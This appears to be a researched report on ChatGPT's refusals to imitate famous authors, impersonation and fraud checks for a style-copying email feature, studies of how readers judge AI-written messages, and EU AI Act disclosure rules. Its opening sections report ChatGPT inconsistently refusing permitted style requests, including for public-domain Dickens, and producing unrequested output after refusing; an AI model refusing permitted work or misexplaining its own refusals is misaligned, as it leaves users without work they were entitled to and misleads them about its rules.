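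When Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't write in his "exact style" and offered an original piece built on small-town dread. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026), published by Android Authority, describes a similar request for the opening of the *Odyssey* as King would write it. ChatGPT again declined to mimic his phrasing, but it used what it called the hallmarks of his style, including conversational narration and psychological tension. It rewrote the same passage in the styles of Shakespeare and Marlowe without objection.

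Two more tests had similar results. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a request for an Agatha Christie mystery, and *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes Fast Company's request for writing in John Steinbeck's style. ChatGPT refused the Steinbeck request and then, without being asked, wrote a 750-word story set in the Depression.

| Author | Died | Who tested it | Did ChatGPT agree to copy the style? | Any books still in US copyright? |
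|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | Living | Ars Technica, Android Authority | No | Yes |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | Engadget | No | Yes, the later ones |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | Fast Company | No | Yes, the later ones |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | Ars Technica | No | Yes, the later ones |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | Ars Technica | No | No |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | Android Authority | Yes | No |
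| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | Android Authority | Yes | No |

ChatGPT told Engadget that it couldn't closely imitate Christie because her works were still under copyright. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. That rule fits every row of the table except Dickens, whose books have been free to copy for more than a century. ChatGPT may have been applying a loose instruction inconsistently, and a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the company's policy. The Next Web found no such rule for text in the December edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment.

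The refusal is also quite soft. Engadget thought it read more like a disclaimer than a firm refusal, since ChatGPT went on to offer a story with Christie's characteristics. Hajdari notes that describing an author's style without naming the author may still work. In No Latency's audit of other companies' assistants, Perplexity also refused, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats, and Google's Gemini complied without any.

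### Copyright covers a text but not a style

US copyright protects the particular words someone uses to express an idea, but not their style as such. This applies to emails as well as novels. Ruth owns her copies of Marta's emails, but she generally can't publish them without permission, because the copyright stays with Marta or her company. Copyright doesn't stop anyone from starting an email with "Quick one:" or putting the bad news in the first sentence.

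An imitation can still infringe if it becomes "substantially similar" to a particular work, as The Next Web points out. This can happen with language models, which sometimes copy whole sentences from their samples, as Gemini did in Gupta and Ishihara's product-review study. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, advises its members not to use AI to mimic other writers' styles and warns that doing so could lead to claims for unfair competition as well as infringement.

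OpenAI has not explained the refusals, but the lawsuits against it are a likely reason. George R.R. Martin and other novelists joined class actions in 2023 over the use of their books in training, and earlier complaints concerned libraries of pirated e-books. These cases are mainly about how OpenAI obtained and used the books, so a good imitation of King would not prove them, but it would still be awkward for OpenAI if plaintiffs presented it in court. One complaint already cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work. Hajdari also mentions a $1.5 billion "ruling" against Anthropic, which was actually a settlement over pirated copies of books, not imitations of anyone's style.

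### Should private people get the same protection?

There are good reasons to treat authors differently. An author sells their writing, so a convincing imitation can take some of their income, whereas there is no market for Marta's emails. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that even expert readers preferred AI imitations once the models had been fine-tuned on an author's books. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted in The Next Web, says that nobody could previously imitate individual creators this well and this cheaply.

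It is also easier to refuse requests to imitate authors than requests to imitate private people. ChatGPT learned King's style in training, and a user normally asks for it by name. ChatGPT has no information about Marta's style until someone supplies her emails, and it can't verify whether that person is Marta, Leo or Tom. If it refused to copy any private person's style, it would also have to refuse Marta's request to copy her own, and Writing Style could not exist.

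The counterargument is that private people have more to lose from deception. Someone reading a Hemingway pastiche usually knows that Hemingway didn't write it, but a client who pays a false invoice because the email sounded like Marta has been defrauded, and Marta may lose the client. She is also less likely than a bestselling novelist to have a publisher and lawyers, so a cynic might say that OpenAI has protected the people most able to sue it.

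That objection is persuasive about the harm but less so about the remedy. Refusing to imitate named authors addresses copyright and competition, whereas Marta needs protection from people who write as her without her consent. OpenAI's ban on impersonation is the right kind of rule for that, and it should also protect King if someone sends his publisher a fake email. Its weakness is enforcement, which a list of forbidden names would not fix.

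### Whether a familiar voice deceives more people

There is little evidence on whether the feature makes impersonation easier. OpenAI's reports of banned accounts show that criminals use its models for impersonation, but not how many recipients believed the messages or whether a better imitation would have fooled more of them.

Wellyanto and colleagues' chat contest comes closer. Seven of the 20 friends and colleagues who took part mistook the AI for the real researcher, although they knew they were looking for a fake and could compare the two conversations side by side. A client opening an email has neither advantage and might be easier to fool.

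But nobody in that study asked the judges for money or a password. The AI may also have convinced people with what it knew from the researcher's old messages rather than its writing style. Judging by the IMPersona study, knowing the writer well seems to help people notice an imitation, so a supplier who hears from Marta twice a year would probably be easier to fool than someone who works beside her.

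Impersonation may not require a good imitation. Jamie Starbuck sent emails in his wife's name for years without AI, even though he misused semicolons in them. Researchers could test the effect of imitation directly by sending unsuspecting recipients the same harmless request in two versions, one in ordinary AI prose and one in the supposed sender's voice, and counting how many people complied with each. Without a result like that, there is no sound estimate of how much Writing Style could add to fraud.

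### Checks that don't depend on phrasing

Familiar phrasing is good evidence of identity only if impostors find it hard to produce. Suppose a firm receives 100 emailed requests to change a supplier's bank details, and 5 are fake. Suppose also that 95% of the genuine ones sound like the supplier. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Share of fakes that sound right | Fakes that sound right | Genuine requests that sound right | Chance that a request that sounds right is fake |
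|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 90.25 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 4 | 90.25 | 4.2% |

If impostors are clumsy, a familiar voice usefully lowers the risk that a message is fake, from 5% to 0.6%. Good imitations leave that risk at 4.2%, so the firm learns almost nothing from a familiar voice. A message that sounds wrong is still worth checking, but it may be a genuine one that the supplier drafted with an ordinary chatbot.

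A better check relies on something an impostor doesn't gain with access to the mailbox. Replying to ask whether the email is real fails because the intruder will answer. Asking about a past project also fails, since the answer is probably in the old messages and ChatGPT could find it in seconds. Asking on Slack is better, unless the intruder has a ChatGPT account connected to both Slack and the mailbox.

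The simplest way to check a request for a payment or password is to phone the person on a number already on file, not one given in the message. Software can now imitate a person's voice, but an impostor would need control of that phone to answer the call. A company can also require a second employee to approve any change of bank details.

A mail server can detect a forged address by checking whether a message came from Marta's company. But a message from her hijacked account also passes this check, so passing doesn't prove that she wrote it. A digital signature made with a key on a separate device is stronger evidence, because someone with only her password can't produce it.

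## How do AI-written messages in a person's voice affect readers and writers?

People tend to think less of a sender once they learn that AI wrote the message, especially if it was an apology or a note of thanks. They rarely suspect AI if nobody tells them. Almost all of this research studied AI writing in general. One experiment did adapt AI suggestions to each writer's style, but it measured how the writers felt about the text, not what recipients thought of the writers. Any conclusion about how Writing Style affects recipients' trust is therefore an inference from less personal tools.

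### When readers know that AI helped

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who study business communication, surveyed 1,158 full-time office workers in the United States for a paper published in 2025. Each participant considered one version of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. According to Dolan's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (2025), there were eight versions. The sender was either the participant or their supervisor, and the AI had done anything from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt. These results for supervisors come from Dolan and from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*:

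| Participants who thought that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt hidden) |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| the message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Heavy AI help did not make the email seem less effective, and most participants said they were comfortable with it. Their complaints were mainly about the supervisor, whom some called lazy or dishonest. Others doubted the competence of a manager who needed help with such a simple email. Participants were more forgiving when they imagined using the same amount of AI themselves. Marta's feeling that a draft is good enough may therefore be a poor guide to how her staff would react if they knew she had used AI.

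The University of Florida also says that employees can often detect AI-generated messages. This survey can't show that, because Cardon and Coman told participants how much the AI had done.

Dolan's *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (2026) describes two experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested how readers respond when they aren't told whether AI wrote a message. In the first, 647 American adults each read one of four emails: a thank-you from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. The researchers told one group that the sender had written the email, another that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about who wrote it.

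The group that knew about the chatbot judged the sender much more harshly. In an account for the University of Michigan, Molnar writes that they used words such as "lazy" and "insincere" for the sender, while readers who believed a person had written the same text used words such as "genuine" and "thoughtful". But the group that was told nothing about who wrote the email rated the sender as highly as the group that was told a person wrote it. A warning that the email might be AI-generated made only a small difference. A second experiment seven months later, with 654 adults and new messages that included an apology for a cancelled dinner, had the same results. Participants who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than the rest.

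All the senders in these experiments were imaginary, so readers didn't know how they normally wrote. Ruth has years of Marta's emails and might notice if one suddenly began "I hope you're well".

### Routine messages and personal ones

The penalty is larger for personal messages. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 Japanese readers rate the supposed author of a text, then told them what percentage of it AI had written or edited and asked them to rate the author again. The percentages were made up; GPT-4o had written all 18 texts.

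The higher the percentage, the further the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Messages to friends lost more than factual texts such as an equipment tutorial, by about a third of a point on trustworthiness and half a point on likability, averaged per question on a seven-point scale. Competence fell less for these messages. One of them was a letter encouraging a friend in hospital, the closest text in these experiments to a condolence note.

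Even a little AI help can make people doubt an apology. One of Nakano and colleagues' readers questioned the sincerity of an apology letter after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which recipients found AI-generated apologies hollow and wanted more personal cues before they would forgive the sender.

The evidence that AI is acceptable for routine notices is less direct. The University of Florida recommends it for meeting reminders and factual announcements, and many of Cardon and Coman's participants said much the same, but the only email those participants judged included congratulations.

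A better test for ordinary office email is Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, published in April 2026. Their 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present his thoughts, or that AI had written it without any help or oversight from JT. These are the average trust ratings, from 1 to 7:

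| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the work email, the difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Readers were also about as willing to use the information in the AI-assisted email as in the one JT wrote alone. Trust fell sharply only when JT had no part in the writing. If Marta gives ChatGPT the facts and checks the draft, her email probably falls between the second and third rows, because the AI writes the sentences but she decides what they should say.

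### Does a closer match remove the objection?

A draft that sounds more like the sender can remove complaints about style, but these were a minority of the complaints that Nakano and colleagues analysed. Of 929 comments, 532 gave negative reasons, and 132 of those (25%) were about awkward or mechanical wording. The others were about lost sincerity, lack of effort, doubtful expertise or using AI where it didn't belong. Even the complaints about wording came only after the researchers mentioned AI, although the text had not changed.

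Zhu and Molnar's second experiment supports this. Readers thought that the sender of an AI-written message had spent less effort on it and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately, and these two beliefs fully explained the lower ratings. Writing Style might help with accuracy if a draft in Marta's usual words is closer to what she means, but it can't help with effort, since its purpose is to save her work.

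So a closer match to the sender's style mostly makes the AI's involvement harder to notice. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that strangers wouldn't notice anyway, which means the match matters most with people who know the sender's writing well. Those people might also mind most if they found out, though none of these experiments tested how recipients react on learning that an AI had copied the sender's style.

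### Are the words still the sender's own?

An email is arguably Marta's once she has reviewed and approved it. She chose the facts, she could have changed any word, and Ruth will hold her responsible if the installers don't come on Wednesday. Many participants in Cardon and Coman's study accepted AI polishing as long as the ideas were still the sender's, and readers in Sahebi and colleagues' study trusted an AI-assisted work email about as much as one its sender wrote alone.

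The argument against these messages is that they make personal wording a less reliable sign of effort and attention. Economists call such a sign a signal, and it works only if it takes effort to send. When anyone can produce a warm paragraph in seconds, readers can't tell from it whether the writer took trouble. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) cites research showing that written applications have lost some of their value as signals for this reason. It also cites an experiment in which people who learned that a friend had used AI for a message thought the friend had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship.

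Which case is stronger depends on what the reader needs from the message. If Ruth wants to know when the panels will arrive, it doesn't matter who wrote the sentence. But a note from Marta after Ruth's mother has died matters mainly because Marta stopped work to think about Ruth, and approving a draft is a poor substitute for that. Writing Style may also imitate Marta least well here, because a mailbox full of emails about printers and floor plans contains few examples of how she comforts someone.

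*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research which found that users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

### Time, effort and ownership

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested personalised AI writing suggestions. In the experiment, 176 people wrote three work texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. Participants received suggestions one sentence at a time, and only when they asked. For half of them, GPT-4o first listed five style features, such as tone and sentence structure, from a sample of their earlier writing. This style profile then guided the suggestions.

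The researchers measured ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own, on a seven-point scale. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points, offsetting 40–50% of the loss, but had almost no effect on how demanding the writing felt or how good the results were.

The figure for personalisation is more reliable because Zhang and colleagues assigned personalisation at random. The fall in people's sense of ownership is harder to interpret because each kind of help went with a different kind of text. People may feel more attached to an email than to a proposal for a software feature, whatever help they get.

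Participants who got personalised suggestions also used more of them. AI supplied around 30% of the words in the assisted texts, and personalisation added about five percentage points. Participants with personalised suggestions therefore wrote less of the text themselves but felt more like its author. Baumler and colleagues found a similar mismatch when people edited AI drafts, so a user's sense that a Writing Style draft is "theirs" is a poor guide to how much of it they wrote.

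Personalising content had the opposite effect. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people highlighted passages in two articles and then wrote an essay with AI help. People whose AI based its suggestions only on their own highlights highlighted more, edited less and felt less ownership of the essay than those whose AI used the full articles. Many had apparently begun highlighting for the AI instead of to understand the topic. This small study tested personalised content, so it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result on style, but it shows that personalising a tool does not always make people feel more in control.

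Evidence is mixed on whether AI suggestions save writers time. Zhang and colleagues' participants found writing with them less demanding and made fewer edits, but took about as long. In an experiment at Cornell University, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that suggestions cut the time to write a text of at least 50 words by 35% for Indian participants and 30% for Americans (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024). The Cornell software offered to complete the sentence whenever the writer paused, which may be why it saved more time. ChatGPT Work writes a whole draft at once, which could save much more, unless the user has to spend that time checking the draft.

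None of these experiments followed people for months, so they can't show whether using AI drafts makes someone a worse writer. Fewer edits could mean less practice at choosing words, but Zhang and colleagues took them as a sign that writers had moved their attention from wording to content.

### Do AI suggestions make people write alike?

In a 2025 conference paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI suggestions push people towards Western ways of writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants got unpersonalised suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

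The AI suggestions made the Indian and American participants' writing more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. AI moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided writing more than it moved American writing towards the Indians'. For example, Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. No Indian participant chose sushi as a favourite food without AI, but sushi appeared in three of the essays written with AI.

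For the leave request, the task most relevant to an office worker, Agarwal and colleagues trained software to tell whether an Indian or an American had written each email. It was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI, but only 60% of the time for emails written with it. Always answering "Indian" would have scored 55% on the AI-assisted emails, since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. The samples were small, and the Indian participants may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians, since they worked on an international survey platform.

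AI can also erase differences between individual writers. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, had AI rewrite 80 emails by 20 Enron employees for clarity and professionalism. Before the rewrite, software matched 71% of the emails to the right person. Afterwards it matched only 19%, compared with 5% for guessing. Most of this loss remained when the AI was asked to preserve the author's voice, but the loss was far smaller when the AI was asked only to correct grammar and spelling. Someone who wants to keep the character of an email they have already written is therefore better off asking for corrections than for a rewrite.

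Personalisation would probably reduce this sameness, though no one appears to have tested whether it helps Indian writers keep an Indian style. Malik and Awan's AI was given only the message it was rewriting, while Writing Style can draw on many earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' tests on Enron emails showed that even a few samples can make it much easier for software to recognise the intended author. In cover letters, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the AI used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset" when it had no writing sample, but that its suggestions often matched the writer's formality and rhythm when it had one.

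There is also some reason to expect cultural content to improve. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o before the experiment, it defaulted to Western suggestions but switched to Indian ones if the existing text gave an Indian context. An Indian user's old emails would supply plenty of context, but a profile limited to habits such as sign-offs and capitalization would not, and the model might still suggest Christmas as the default festival.

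### Telling people about the AI

Most readers want to know whether AI helped write a message. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.4 out of 7. The researchers describe a "disclosure paradox", in which people ask for honesty and then punish it, giving senders a reason to hide AI help. In their data, the problem seems smaller for work email, where readers trusted JT about as much when he admitted to AI help. The incentive to hide it is stronger for personal messages, where disclosure hurts the sender more.

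Employers can set their own rules on disclosing AI-written email, and anyone using Writing Style at work should check them. Good figures on how many employers require disclosure are hard to find. The experiments suggest a workable policy in which staff write praise, apologies and condolences themselves and label any message that nobody has reviewed. Labeling every delivery update would give clients little useful information.

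In the European Union, the transparency rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm COBALT notes that it left this date in place. Three of the duties in Article 50 could be relevant to AI-written text:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions | Marta's email to Ruth |
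|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | The system's provider | Cases where it is obvious | Not covered, because Ruth is corresponding with Marta |
| Mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read | The system's provider, here OpenAI | Help with standard editing, or no substantial change to what the user wrote | Probably covered, but the duty is OpenAI's |
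| Disclose that AI generated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The organisation or professional using the AI | Human review or editorial control, if someone takes editorial responsibility | Not covered, because it is a private email |

Article 50 therefore doesn't require Marta to tell Ruth that ChatGPT drafted an ordinary work email. The third duty also wouldn't apply if her company published an AI-written article about museum safety, as long as a person had reviewed the article and the company took editorial responsibility for it.

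According to Usercentrics, which sells privacy-compliance software, the amendments gave some providers a four-month grace period for the marking duty, which ended on 2 December 2026. Such a mark is meant for software to read, so Ruth wouldn't normally see it, and Marta's edits might remove it.

National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the EU's AI Office can step in when one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

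An email that no one reads before it goes out is a harder case. If Marta set up a task to answer Ruth's messages automatically, Ruth would arguably be interacting with an AI system, and the first duty might require OpenAI to make sure Ruth knew that.
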